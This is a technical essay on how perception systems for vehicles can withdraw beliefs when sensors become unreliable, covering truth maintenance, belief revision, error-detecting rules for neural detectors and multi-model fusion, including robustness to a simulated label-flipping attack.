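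The second list lets the system make assumptions. For example, a designer can justify "camera 1 is reliable" by the fact that "camera 1 is faulty" is out. The system then treats the camera as reliable until it has a reason not to. When a monitor raises an alarm, "camera 1 is faulty" gains a justification and comes in, so "camera 1 is reliable" goes out. The alarm can itself depend on the assumption that the monitor is reliable. If that assumption fails, "camera 1 is faulty" goes out and "camera 1 is reliable" comes back in, as in the case of the grey wall.

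The simplest way to withdraw a statement is to empty the database and add back everything else. *Implementing Retraction*, a short teaching note, points out that this wastes effort, because most withdrawals have limited effects. A truth maintenance system instead follows links from the withdrawn statement to the statements that depend on it, withdraws any that have no other support, and repeats the process from each one it withdraws. It can mark withdrawn statements as out instead of deleting them, so that they are easy to restore.

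The program must not let beliefs support each other in a circle. In Doyle's algebra example, *X* + *Y* = 4, so *X* = 1 implies *Y* = 3, and *Y* = 3 implies *X* = 1. If the system loses its outside reason for believing one of these values and then checks each value separately, each still appears to be justified by the other. A tracker could make a similar mistake if it accepts a faint detection because it lies on an existing track, and then keeps the track because of that detection.

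Doyle's program therefore requires *well-founded* support, a chain of valid justifications that doesn't loop back on itself. *Truth-Maintenance Procedure* describes one way to enforce this. The program lists the changed node and everything downstream of it, and temporarily suspends their labels. It then looks for a well-founded justification for each node on the list, marks the node *in* if it finds one and *out* if it doesn't, and passes any change on to the nodes that depend on it.

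### An obstacle with two sources

Suppose camera 1 reports a pedestrian 12 metres ahead, and a lidar reports a solid object in the same place. There is no doubt that both reports were issued, but what the system can infer from them depends on two assumptions: that camera 1 is reliable and that the lidar is reliable.

| Belief | Justifications | After the system stops trusting camera 1 |
|---|---|---|
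| Pedestrian | Camera 1's report, with camera 1 reliable | Out |
| Obstacle | The pedestrian; or the lidar's report, with the lidar reliable | In |
| May step into the lane | The pedestrian | Out |
| Lane blocked | The obstacle | In |
| Two sensors agree | Both reports, with both sources reliable | Out |

When "camera 1 is reliable" goes out, the program suspends the labels of all five beliefs. The only justification for "pedestrian" depends on the camera, so "pedestrian" goes out, and so does "may step into the lane", which depends on it. "Obstacle" loses the support of "pedestrian" but is still supported by the lidar, so it stays in, as does "lane blocked". "Two sensors agree" depends on both assumptions, so it goes out. If the car had narrowed its safety margin because two sensors agreed on the object's position, it should now widen the margin again.

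The car's software still has a justification for braking, but no longer has one for predicting that the object will move. The effect depends on how the software treats objects of unknown type. Uber's test vehicle predicted that they would stay put, so withdrawing "pedestrian" would be dangerous in that vehicle. A safer default is to assume that an unidentified object may move unless there is a justification for classifying it as fixed. Doyle's second list can express this default directly, with "may move" justified by "fixed object" being out.

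### Withdrawing a report that nothing is there

Suppose camera 1 also reported that the left lane was empty. Once the system stops relying on the camera, "left lane clear" goes out. "Left lane blocked" was already out and stays out, because no source has reported anything in that lane. With both nodes out, the system draws no conclusion about whether the left lane is clear or blocked.

Doyle stresses that "in" and "out" record whether the system has a reason to believe a statement, not whether the statement is true. In his experience, confusing the two is the most common cause of justifications that no labelling can satisfy, such as one that makes a node in only if it is out. The simplest truth maintenance systems can't detect on their own that "clear" and "blocked" conflict. Ingargiola, in the teaching notes *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems*, explains that someone has to add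 a justification that derives a contradiction from the two statements together.

The same confusion can turn a withdrawal into a false assurance. A planner might have the rule "the lane is clear if 'obstacle' is out". In the two-sensor example, losing the camera does no harm under this rule, because the lidar keeps "obstacle" in. If the lidar then fails too, "obstacle" goes out and "lane clear" comes in, so the car would conclude that its lane was clear after losing both sensors.

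The remedy is to conclude that a lane is "clear" only when a source still considered reliable has reported it empty. Because many detectors list only the objects they find, the system also has to log which areas the detector examined and found empty in each frame, so that those entries can be withdrawn if the detector is later doubted.

### Labelling beliefs with their assumptions

Doyle's system represents one set of beliefs at a time. To find which statements would hold if camera 1 were sound and the lidar faulty, it has to relabel the affected part of the network, and relabel it again to go back. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) avoids this by storing with each statement the sets of assumptions that are enough to support it.

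Let C stand for "camera 1 is reliable" and L for "the lidar is reliable". The label for "pedestrian" contains one set, {C}, because the conclusion follows from C alone. The label for "obstacle" contains two sets, {C} and {L}, because either assumption is enough. The label for "two sensors agree" contains only {C, L}, because both assumptions are needed. The system doesn't list {C, L} for "obstacle", since the smaller sets already cover that case.

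To withdraw C, the system checks each label for a set that contains only assumptions it still accepts. When it accepts only L, the set {L} passes, so the system keeps "obstacle". The sets {C} and {C, L} fail, so it withdraws "pedestrian" and "two sensors agree". If the camera later proves reliable, the system repeats the check with C included and restores the old beliefs without repeating any inference.

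The labels are only as accurate as the assumptions behind them. Thick fog can both hide a scene from a camera and scatter a lidar's light. If C and L are the only assumptions, the system will treat the lidar as independent support even in such fog. A better model adds the assumption A, "the air is clear", which gives "obstacle" the sets {C, A} and {L, A}. When fog arrives and the system withdraws A, neither set supports "obstacle" any longer, so the system withdraws that conclusion too. The car then needs to treat the road ahead as unknown, for the reasons above.

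This approach also allows a system to reason while its sources disagree. De Kleer developed it partly for finding faults in electronic circuits. His earlier program LOCAL assumed that each component worked, predicted measurements from those assumptions, and used contradictions to narrow down which component had failed. The same method works for sensors. Suppose a second camera reports that the spot 12 metres ahead is clear, and let D be the assumption that this camera is reliable. The spot can't be clear and contain an obstacle at the same time, so C and D can't both hold, and neither can L and D. De Kleer calls each of these incompatible sets a *nogood*. The largest consistent sets are {C, L} and {D}, so the system should trust either the first camera and the lidar or the second camera.

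Tracking all these possibilities can take a lot of computation. Ingargiola notes that *n* assumptions have 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible combinations, which is about a million for 20 assumptions. The system can reduce the work by skipping any set that contains a nogood and, once it has found a set that supports a belief, skipping every larger set that contains it. A few assumptions about whole sensors are manageable. Giving every output its own assumption would let the system withdraw detections one at a time, but a camera running at 30 frames a second would add at least 1,800 assumptions a minute.

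### Choosing which observation to discard

A nogood shows that at least one source is wrong, but not which one. Doyle's program removes a contradiction by tracing it back to its assumptions and withdrawing one of them, but the network of justifications doesn't guarantee that it picks the right one. Research on *belief revision*, the logic of changing beliefs to fit new information, offers a way to choose which assumption to withdraw.

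The standard rules of belief revision date from 1985 and require an agent to accept each new observation while keeping as many of its old beliefs as it can. Applied to a robot, they would make the latest camera frame override any earlier belief that conflicts with it, even in thick fog. Hunter and Delgrande (2014), in *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations*, develop an alternative that can reject observations and revise beliefs about the past.

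Their main example is a test with litmus paper. An agent believes that it holds litmus paper, dips it into a liquid, and sees that it stays white. Real litmus paper would have turned red or blue. If the agent simply adds the observation to its current beliefs, it may conclude that it is holding white litmus paper, which is impossible after the dip. It should conclude that the paper was never litmus paper, and that the liquid may still be an acid or a base. The observation gives the agent reason to doubt its instrument and to withdraw the trust it had in it before the test.

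Hunter and Delgrande write this as

$$\kappa_0=\kappa * \bigcap_i \alpha_i^{-1}(\bar{A}_i),\qquad \kappa_i=\kappa_0\diamond A_1\diamond\cdots\diamond A_i$$

Here $\kappa$ is the set of situations that the agent first considered possible, $*$ is revision, and $\diamond$ gives the effect of an action. The term $\alpha_i^{-1}(\bar{A}_i)$ is the set of starting situations from which the first *i* actions would lead to what the agent observed at step *i*. The agent turns every observation into a condition on the starting situation, revises its initial beliefs once, and then replays its actions from the revised beliefs.

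A robot could test a camera this way by switching on its headlights in a dark garage. If the image stays exactly the same, the robot can infer that the camera had already stopped updating, and doubt the earlier frames as well. A blown bulb would also explain the unchanged image, but the method excludes that possibility because it assumes that actions never fail.

The formula works when all the observations can be true together. When they can't, Hunter and Delgrande rank each observation by reliability and discard observations until the rest are consistent. The method discards no more than it has to and protects the most reliable observations first. If every observation has a different rank, there is exactly one result. With ties there may be several, and a cautious agent can believe only what all the results have in common.

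Ranking sources by reliability leaves open whether several less reliable sources can outweigh a more reliable one. Suppose a lidar reports an obstacle and two lower-ranked cameras both report a clear path. The method keeps the lidar's report and discards both camera reports. Hunter and Delgrande mention an alternative that discards as few observations as possible, which here would keep the camera reports and discard the lidar's. They see reasonable arguments for both approaches and no clear theoretical advantage for either.

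Unlike ranks, probabilities can reflect whether the sensors' errors are independent. Suppose the lidar reports an obstacle and two cameras report none. The lidar is right 95% of the time and each camera 90%, whether or not there is an obstacle. If their errors are independent and an obstacle is as likely as not beforehand, the odds of an obstacle are 19 × 1/9 × 1/9, which gives a probability of about 19%. If the cameras share a windscreen and always make the same errors, they count as one camera, and the probability rises to about 68%.

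Hunter and Delgrande also describe ranking observations by recency, so that newer ones override older ones. They use this ranking for most of their paper because it simplifies the presentation, and acknowledge that others have criticised it. Ranking by recency suits a changing scene seen by a sensor whose reliability stays constant, but it is a poor choice for a car entering fog, because the newest images are the least reliable.

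The method discards an observation only when there is a conflict, however it assigns the ranks. If a fogged camera is the only sensor that reports a pedestrian, nothing contradicts the report, so it stays no matter how low its rank. Ranking therefore helps with rebutting evidence but does not replace withdrawing a conclusion because its source is in doubt.

A mistaken observation can also do lasting damage if the system permanently rules out whatever conflicts with it. Ma, Liu and Miller (2012), in *Belief change with noisy sensing in the situation calculus*, give the example of an agent in Room 1 of a two-room building with both lights off. The agent considers two possibilities, the true one and a false one in which it is in Room 2 with both lights on. A faulty light sensor reports that the light is on, so the agent discards the true possibility. An accurate sensor then reports that the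 agent is in Room 1, which contradicts the only possibility left, so the agent can't continue.

Ma and colleagues' remedy is to keep every possibility and change its score. Possibilities with lower scores are more plausible, and the agent believes whatever is true in all the possibilities that score 0. In the example, the false possibility starts at 0 and the true one at 1. Each reading adds 2 points, one more than the highest starting score, to every possibility that conflicts with it. It also lowers the scores of all the possibilities that match it by the same amount, so that the lowest becomes 0. The faulty light reading raises the true possibility to 3. The correct room reading then lowers it to 0 and raises the false one to 2, so the agent ends with the right belief.

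Under this scoring, the agent believes its latest reading whenever that reading fits at least one possibility, because only matching possibilities can then score 0. One bad reading can therefore overturn a long run of good ones until another reading corrects it.

Ma and colleagues prove a lower bound on how often the agent's beliefs are right in the long run if it keeps repeating a series of actions whose accurate results would identify the true situation. The bound is the product of the accuracies of the readings in the series. In their example, the agent senses which room it is in, checks the light, goes to the other room and checks the light there. If each of these three readings is right 90% of the time, the agent's beliefs are right at least 72.9% of the time. Multiplying the accuracies treats the errors as independent, so the bound doesn't cover a lens that stays fogged throughout the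 series.

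## Rules that strike out suspect outputs, and what they cost

The logical methods in the previous section withdraw a conclusion when a condition such as fog discredits its source, but they don't identify such conditions. *Error detecting and correcting rules* use conditions learned from a model's past mistakes. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (Xi, Scaria and colleagues, 2023) introduced them for neural networks that label GPS tracks as walking, cycling, bus, driving or train journeys. Later work applies them to images.

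### The rules and their conditions

A detecting rule has this form:

$$\text{error}(x)\leftarrow \text{pred}_{\alpha}(x)\wedge\bigl(\text{cond}_1(x)\vee\dots\vee\text{cond}_k(x)\bigr)$$

If the model gives *x* the label α and at least one of the listed conditions holds, the system treats the label as an error and replaces it with "unknown". A rule for pedestrians might reject the label if the bounding box is taller than any pedestrian in the training data, or if a second detector labels the same object a signpost. Each class has its own rule because a condition that indicates an error for pedestrians may not do so for lorries.

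A correcting rule also supplies a new label. For example, it might change "pedestrian" to "cyclist" when the object is moving at 25 km/h.

Engineers propose conditions, and an algorithm selects those that mark errors. One condition used by Xi and colleagues is that a track's speed exceeds a limit based on the training data. Others come from extra yes-or-no classifiers, one for each class. If the main network labels a track "bus" but the separate classifier for trains returns "yes", the bus label is suspect.

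*Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (Kricheli, Vo and colleagues, 2024) also uses contradictions between a model's own labels. Its military-vehicle model gives each image a narrow label, such as the tank type T-14, and a broad one, such as "tank". "T-14" and "self-propelled artillery" can't both be right for the same image. The algorithm learns such contradictions from the training data, without being given a list of which vehicles belong to which broad class.

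Contradictions alone reveal few errors. The model gave contradictory labels on 126 of 1,621 test images but the wrong narrow label on about 740, so contradictions could expose at most 17% of those mistakes. The rules therefore need other conditions, and Kricheli and colleagues add some based on the outputs of other models.

### Learning a rule within a limit on lost recall

Striking out labels can remove correct ones, so Xi and colleagues set a limit, ε, on how much a rule may reduce recall. Their algorithm tries to raise precision as far as possible within that limit.

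Suppose the training data contain 1,000 real pedestrians and ε is 0.1, so the pedestrian rule may strike out at most 100 correct labels. The algorithm starts with an empty rule and discards every condition that would exceed this limit on its own. From the rest, it adds the condition that catches the most errors, perhaps "a second detector disagrees", which catches 120 wrong labels and strikes out 80 correct ones. The algorithm then rechecks the remaining conditions. If one would catch 40 more errors but strike out 30 more correct labels, the algorithm drops it, because the rule would then strike out 110 correct labels. The rule is complete when no remaining condition fits within the limit.

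This greedy search is fast but may miss the best rule, because two smaller conditions might together catch more errors within the same limit. Xi and colleagues prove that both the errors caught and the correct labels lost show diminishing returns as conditions are added, which gives a known bound on how far the greedy search can fall short of the best rule. In their tests on data that resembled the training data, recall never fell by more than ε and often fell by much less.

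Kricheli and colleagues choose conditions by how well they detect errors instead of by the precision of the labels that remain. They maximise the *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. Here precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong labels that are flagged. On three image datasets, their rules scored 83%, 78% and 66%. A neural network trained to predict the same errors scored 80%, 69% and 64%, and Xi and colleagues' algorithm, with the same candidate conditions, scored 83%, 73% and 46%. The rules beat the neural network by only two or three points on two of the datasets, but an engineer can read a rule and see why it rejected a label.

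The learned contradictions can also improve the model itself. When Kricheli and colleagues used them as constraints in training, the accuracy of the narrow labels rose from 54% to 62% on military vehicles, but by only half a percentage point on a set of ImageNet photographs.

### The effect on precision and recall

In *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025) work out exactly how a rule changes a model's precision and recall. Suppose a detector issues 1,000 pedestrian outputs with a precision of 0.80, and there are 1,000 real pedestrians. A condition fires on 20% of the outputs, and 60% of those are wrong.

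| | Before | Struck out | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 800 | 80 | 720 |
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Precision | 0.80 | | 0.90 |
| Recall | 0.80 | | 0.72 |

Precision rises to 0.90, but the rule removes a tenth of the correct detections. If *P* is precision, *R* is recall, *s* is the share of outputs on which the condition fires and *w* is the share of those that are wrong, the general results are

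$$P_{\text{new}}-P=\frac{s}{1-s}\bigl(w-(1-P)\bigr),\qquad R-R_{\text{new}}=(1-w)\,s\,\frac{R}{P}$$

With the numbers above, precision rises by 0.25 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.10, and recall falls by 0.40 × 0.20 × 1 = 0.08.

The precision result holds because removing a batch of outputs raises precision only if the batch has a higher error rate than the full set. The detector is wrong 20% of the time, so a condition improves precision only if more than 20% of the outputs it flags are wrong. If only 10% of them were wrong, striking them out would lower precision from 0.8 to 0.775. The fraction *s*/(1 − *s*) is the ratio of outputs removed to outputs kept.

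Recall falls because some of the flagged outputs are correct. These correct flagged outputs make up (1 − *w*)*s* of all outputs, and multiplying by *R*/*P* converts this into a share of all real pedestrians. Striking out outputs cannot raise recall, because it adds no detections. Both results come from counting, so they hold even if the condition and the model's errors depend on each other.

Shakarian and colleagues also show that a condition for marking errors must fire on at least as large a share of wrong outputs as of all outputs. If it fires on only 5% of the errors, it can fire on at most 5% of all outputs, so it can remove few correct ones.

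The rule in the example leaves the detector's F1 score at exactly 0.80, because the gain in precision offsets the loss of recall. In practice, misses and false alarms are rarely equally harmful. The rule prevents 120 false alarms and causes 80 misses, so it is worth using only if a miss is less than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. A car that could hit someone it fails to detect should keep these detections, even though most of them are wrong.

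### Why a wrong label may not reveal the right one

Suppose the 200 flagged outputs in the example are really 80 pedestrians, 70 cyclists and 50 signposts. The label "pedestrian" is wrong 60% of the time, so there is good reason to doubt it. But it is still the most likely label, at 40%, compared with 35% for "cyclist".

Relabelling all 200 as cyclists would add 70 correct cyclist labels and 130 wrong ones. If the detector had already issued 400 cyclist labels, 300 of them correct, the precision of its cyclist labels would fall from 75% to 62%. Shakarian and colleagues prove that, in general, relabelling cannot raise the new class's precision if the relabelled outputs are correct less often than that class's existing labels. Adding a batch with a below-average success rate lowers the average. Recall for cyclists would rise in this example, so the change might still suit a system that needs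 to find as many cyclists as possible.

With only two possible labels, ruling one out leaves the other. An object detector has more possibilities, including that the box contains no object, so ruling out one label doesn't establish another. Evidence for a new label could come from a second detector that reports "cyclist" and is usually right when the two disagree.

Xi and colleagues' results show that rules can detect errors well without correcting them well. For one of their three networks, the rules found errors with 98.7% precision and 98.2% recall. Yet when they applied both detecting and correcting rules to the five travel modes, that network's overall accuracy stayed at 75.5%. The other two networks gained just over one percentage point each.

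### When the setting changes

A condition that marks errors in the training data may not mark them in other data. Shakarian and colleagues therefore define a condition as *error detecting* for a particular data distribution if the model's precision is no higher when the condition holds. It is *distribution invariant* across a set of distributions if it is error detecting for every one of them.

They expect contradictory labels to pass this test, since two incompatible labels can't both be right in any weather. But if fog made the broad labels unreliable and didn't affect the narrow ones, most contradictions would come from wrong broad labels. A rule that struck out the narrow label would then mostly remove correct labels.

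A condition can also stop helping because the model gets worse. Suppose fog lowers the detector's precision from 0.80 to 0.35, while 60% of the flagged outputs are still wrong. Since 65% of all outputs are now wrong, the flagged ones are slightly better than average, and striking them out lowers precision to about 0.34. The condition might also become more accurate in fog, but checking this would require labelled data from fog.

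Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Distribution Shift*, ran a direct test with simulated aerial images of a city. They trained six detectors to find pedestrians, vehicles, vegetation and construction. One learned from images without weather effects, and the others each learned from images dominated by dust, fog, falling maple leaves, rain or snow. The rules came from the same training images as the detectors. On new images from its own setting, each detector had a precision of 0.73 to 0.76. The test sets then mixed several weather effects, and these are the results on the first set of 1,000 images:

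| Training weather | Precision without rules | Precision with rules | Recall without rules | Recall with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effects | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Snow | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Dust | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Maple leaves | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Rain | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Fog | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The rules worked very well for the detector trained without weather effects. About 95% of the outputs they struck out were wrong, by an estimate from the rounded figures. That detector still missed three-quarters of the objects, and striking out outputs cannot recover missed objects. For the snow and dust detectors, the rules lowered recall more than they raised precision. They changed nothing for the other three detectors. Results were similar on the other two mixed test sets.

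The results may be weak because a detector makes fewer mistakes on the images it was trained on, which leaves the rule learner few errors to learn from. Some conditions may also not suit the new weather. One example from Ngu and colleagues tests whether the colours inside a box are green, which makes sense for vegetation in clear weather but not under snow.

Labelled examples from the new setting help. In one experiment, Xi and colleagues left walking and driving out of the networks' training data. Rules learned from the same data could reject a wrong label but could never assign either missing mode, and the reported accuracy gains were 6.4% to 8.5%. When the rules could also learn from 20% of the samples of the missing modes, the gains rose to 17–18%.

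### Choosing which models to accept

Filtering one model's outputs can only reduce recall, but another model may have labelled the same object correctly. Leiva and colleagues therefore combine several models, and their method selects which *model-class pairs* to accept, such as the fog-trained detector's "vehicle" labels. With six models and four classes, there are 24 pairs and about 17 million ways to accept or reject them.

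An object receives a label if a model assigns that label, no error rule strikes the label out, and the method accepts that model's labels for that class. The method chooses the pairs of model and class to accept that produce the most labels in total, while keeping the rate of conflicts within a limit, δ. A conflict occurs when one object receives two incompatible labels, such as "vehicle" and "pedestrian".

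This is a form of *abduction*, which means finding a hypothesis that explains the observations. Here the observations are the models' outputs, and the hypothesis is a choice of which pairs to trust. Aiming for the most labels keeps the method from discarding too much, and the conflict limit keeps it from accepting everything. But only disagreement counts against a pair, so if every model labels a kiosk as a vehicle, the method can keep the wrong label.

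Leiva and colleagues offer two ways to find the pairs. The exact method is an *integer program*, an optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables and linear constraints. The variables represent which pairs the method rejects, which labels each object receives and where labels conflict. A standard solver finds the best combination, but its running time can grow very quickly in the worst case.

The greedy method goes through the pairs one at a time. For each pair, it tries error rules of different strictness and keeps the version that adds the most labels without breaking the conflict limit. It never revises an earlier choice, so the result can depend on the order of the pairs. Suppose model A labels 60 objects "vehicle", and model B labels those 60 and 40 others "construction". If the greedy method processes A first and the error rules strike nothing out, it accepts A's 60 labels and then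 rejects B's because of the conflicts. The exact method would reject A's labels and keep all 100 of B's, though B could still be wrong.

If an object still has several labels at the end, a tie-breaker keeps the one with the highest confidence score. Removing the tie-breaker did not change the exact method's results but reduced the greedy method's F1 score by 10% to 17%.

### Results in simulated weather

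Leiva and colleagues tested the method on an extended version of Ngu and colleagues' simulated dataset. They again used six detectors, each trained in one setting, and added 12 test sets to the original three. The new sets ranged from having one dominant weather effect to combining several.

Across the 15 sets, the exact method with the tie-breaker improved on the best single detector by a relative average of 13.6% in F1 and 16.6% in accuracy. In absolute terms, F1 rose by about 0.05 on average, with the largest increase from 0.45 to 0.57 and the smallest from 0.57 to 0.58. On the hardest set, it rose from 0.18 to 0.21, which is still very poor. The greedy method's F1 was higher than the best single detector's on eight sets, equal on three and lower on four.

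Comparing the method with the best single detector is demanding, because someone entering a new setting wouldn't know which detector was best there. Other parts of the test made the task easier than real use. All the images came from a simulator, so the results don't show how the method handles real fog or a dirty lens. Leiva and colleagues also used the true position of each object to match up the detectors' boxes, so the experiment tested how well the method labels objects known to exist, but not whether it can reject a box around nothing. The reported results appear to use the conflict limits that scored best, usually between 0.1 and 0.3, and finding those limits requires already knowing the right answers.

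### A coordinated attack on the labels

In August 2026, Leiva, Ma and colleagues extended the method in *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*. They replaced the hand-written conditions and tested the method against an attacker who makes several models agree on a wrong label.

One of the hand-written conditions checked whether the centre of a pedestrian's box lies on a street, which requires a map of the streets in the image. The new condition uses only each detector's *embeddings*, lists of 1,024 numbers that describe what the detector found in each box. For each of the four classes, the method groups the embeddings from the detector's training data into three clusters and stores their centres. A small classifier then uses the distances from a new output's embedding to all 12 centres to estimate the probability that the output is wrong.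 For example, an output labelled "vehicle" is suspect if its embedding is far from the centres of all three vehicle clusters.

On the test sets compared, the final F1 scores with the new and the hand-written conditions differed by less than 0.002, so the extension removes a lot of manual work with almost no loss in F1. But the two versions flagged very different outputs. On one test set, only 4.7% of the outputs flagged by either version were flagged by both. Leiva and colleagues see the two as complementary, although combining them did not improve the final score. The scores may also be similar because the error rules have little influence on the final result. In the shifted weather, the new error detectors caught only 19% of errors on average, though 74% of the outputs they flagged were wrong.

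The study used newer detectors and compared the method with several voting rules. The strongest rule was plurality voting, which picks the most common label among the detectors that found the object and settles ties by confidence. Without an attack, plurality voting and the exact method had almost the same average F1, 0.636 and 0.632, and both beat the best single detector's 0.55. The exact method had clearly beaten a majority vote in the earlier study, so that advantage doesn't hold for every combination of detectors and voting rule.

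In the simulated attack, each object had a probability *p* of being a target. For each target, the attacker picked three of the six detectors and made them all give the same wrong label. This is difficult for voting because the correct label can at best tie with the wrong one.

| Average F1 over 15 test sets | No attack | *p* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
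| Plurality voting | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Greedy method | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Exact method | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

At the highest attack rate, the exact method's F1 was 22% higher than plurality voting's but had still fallen by a third from its original value. The exact method matched or beat plurality voting on every test set when *p* was 0.4 or higher.

The attack changed the detectors' labels without changing the images. If the attacker relabelled a vehicle as a pedestrian, the detection would presumably keep the vehicle's embedding, which would make the false label easier to detect. An attacker who altered the scene, for example by putting a printed pattern on a vehicle, could change the embedding as well as the label. These results don't show how well the method would resist such an attack.

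The exact method is also slow. It took 264 to 349 seconds to process a test set, while the greedy method took 2 to 20 seconds. Either could help clean up a recorded map, but both are too slow for a car that has to brake.

Leiva and colleagues also ran the method on real aerial photographs of vehicles, using one detector for colour images and one for infrared. The detectors almost never gave the same object different labels, so the method had almost no conflicts to resolve. It scored the same F1 as plurality voting, 0.672, slightly below the infrared detector's 0.680. When an attacker changed one detector's label for 90% of the objects, the exact and greedy methods scored 0.395 and 0.410, compared with 0.376 for voting.

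Even without the attack, about 21% of the combined outputs were wrong, although the detectors almost never conflicted. Some errors cause no conflict because both detectors make them. A false detection from only one detector also causes no conflict, because the method compares the labels detectors give an object and does not count a missing detection as disagreement.

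## Why logical retraction falls short for statistical models

Researchers designed truth maintenance for programs that reason with explicit rules. A neural network also produces conclusions, but it doesn't produce a list of reasons to record.

Logical retraction assumes that a conclusion has separable reasons, that a system either accepts an output or doesn't, that an unreliable output is worthless, and that sources fail independently. Trained models only partly fit these assumptions. *Truth Maintenance Under Uncertainty* (Fu, 2013), which dates from 1988, identified part of the problem: Doyle's method resolves an inconsistency by changing as few beliefs as possible but has no notion of uncertainty.

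### Separable reasons

When a camera and a lidar both support "obstacle", the system can remove one reason and check whether the other is enough. The parts of an image don't support a network's output independently. Suppose a pedestrian detector gives a score of 0.1 when it detects neither a head nor legs, 0.3 when it detects one of them, and 0.9 when it detects both. The legs add 0.2 if the head is hidden and 0.6 if the head is visible. If the apparent head and legs both turn out to be smears on the lens, subtracting 0.6 for each would leave a meaningless score of −0.3.

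If the system blanks out the smeared pixels and runs the network again, the network treats the blank patch as part of the scene, and the new score may depend on whether the patch is black, grey or blurred. Training adjusts each weight to many images at once, so no weight stands for a single premise such as "it has legs". The system can therefore withdraw only the broad premise that this source is reliable here.

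That premise is often enough for logical retraction. Shakarian and colleagues' error rules work without access to a model's weights, and their conditions can cover the environment, the sensor, the model or its metadata. A system can therefore reject one detector's pedestrian labels on rainy nights while keeping its vehicle labels. This retraction is coarser than removing one step of an argument.

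Retracting outputs by finer conditions takes more data, because reliability has to be estimated for each combination of conditions. Estimating a reliability of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 140 labelled outputs. Ten classes, four kinds of weather, and day or night make 80 combinations, which require about 11,000 labelled outputs. Adding three levels of dirt on the lens raises the total to about 33,000, and some combinations may be too rare to provide 140 each. Retracting by coarser conditions takes fewer labelled outputs but removes more good outputs along with the bad ones.

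Fu tried to locate faults inside the reasoning itself. If a rule-based program makes a wrong diagnosis, the cause may be a bad rule or bad input data. Fu turned the program into a network in which each connection is a rule and its weight is the rule's strength. Another connection links each observation to the fact it reports, and its weight shows how far to trust that observation. The method then compares the program's conclusions with the correct ones and adjusts the weights by backpropagation:

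$$\Delta W_{ji}=r\,D_j\,\frac{dO_j}{dW_{ji}},\qquad D_j=T_j-O_j$$

Here $O_j$ is the network's belief in conclusion *j*, $T_j$ is the correct belief, and $r$ sets the size of each step. A connection changes most when the error is large and the conclusion is sensitive to that connection. An intermediate conclusion has no known correct value, so its error is the sum of the errors in the conclusions it supports, each multiplied by the weight of the connecting rule.

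Fu's method trains the network three times to distinguish bad rules from bad data. The first run adjusts only the data connections, the second only the rules, and the third both. If only the first run fixes the error, the fault is in the data, and if only the second does, it is in the rules. If each of these two runs fixes the error, the results don't show which is at fault, and an expert has to decide.

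Fu tested the method on 50 rules for diagnosing jaundice, adding between one and ten wrong rules in each of ten experiments. The method removed 44 of the 55 wrong rules and none of the original ones, and average accuracy rose from 78.5% to 95.5%. These figures come from the same 20 cases that trained the network, so they don't show how well the repaired rules would diagnose new patients.

Blaming particular connections for an error makes sense in Fu's network because a doctor can read each connection as a rule. Modern perception networks are also trained with backpropagation, but it spreads the error over millions of weights that don't correspond to rules. Backpropagation also needs the correct answer, which a car usually doesn't have when its camera's reliability is in question.

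### Accepting or rejecting an output outright

Suppose a system accepts "obstacle" whenever its probability is above 50%. In the obstacle example, the camera has raised an alarm. Before considering the alarm, the system puts the chance that the camera was degraded at 15%. Once the alarm is included, the probability of an obstacle is 52%. If slightly thicker fog raises the initial chance of degradation to 17%, the probability of an obstacle falls to 49%. The system then withdraws "obstacle", "lane blocked" and whatever else depends on them, although the evidence has hardly changed. If the camera were certain to be degraded, the probability of an obstacle would fall to 10%, but the accepted beliefs would not change any further.

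Accepted outputs can also combine into a conclusion that is probably false. Suppose a map divides a route into 100 sections, and the system accepts "clear" for each section because each output has a 99% chance of being correct. Together, these outputs logically imply that the whole route is clear. But if the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 outputs are correct is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37. Each output would need to be 99.99% reliable for the whole set to have a 99% chance of being correct. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after an author who believes every sentence in a book but admits in the preface that some are surely wrong.

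A system can avoid yes-or-no acceptance without giving up recorded reasons. Falkenhainer (2013), in *Towards a General-Purpose Belief Maintenance System*, a design from the 1980s, keeps Doyle's network of statements and links but stores two numbers with each statement, the support for it and the support against it. In a truth maintenance system, one justification is enough and further ones add nothing. In Falkenhainer's system, each source adds support. If there is no evidence against a statement, supports *a* and *c* combine to

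$$1-(1-a)(1-c)$$

Suppose the camera gives "obstacle" a support of 0.8 and the lidar gives it 0.6, for a combined support of 0.92. The combining rule has to be reversible, so that the system can remove the camera's contribution and recover exactly the lidar's 0.6. The system can also lower the camera's support without removing it. If fog reduces that support to 0.3, the system replaces the 0.8 with 0.3, and the combined support becomes 0.72. The system can still apply a threshold when a program needs a yes-or-no answer, without changing the stored support.

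To find the support for several statements all being true, the system adds their individual supports and subtracts one less than the number of statements, with a minimum of zero. Ten statements with a support of 0.99 each have a combined support of 0.90, but 100 of them have zero. This is the correct lower limit if nothing is known about how the errors are related, but for 100 statements it is far below the 0.37 that independent errors would give.

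Reversibility also has limits. The formula for subtracting evidence fails if a source had a support of exactly 1, because it then divides zero by zero. The system also doesn't allow circular support, so it would exclude the earlier example of a track and a faint detection that support each other. Falkenhainer found that retraction in such loops would require removing and rebuilding all the support at every change, which is too slow to be practical.

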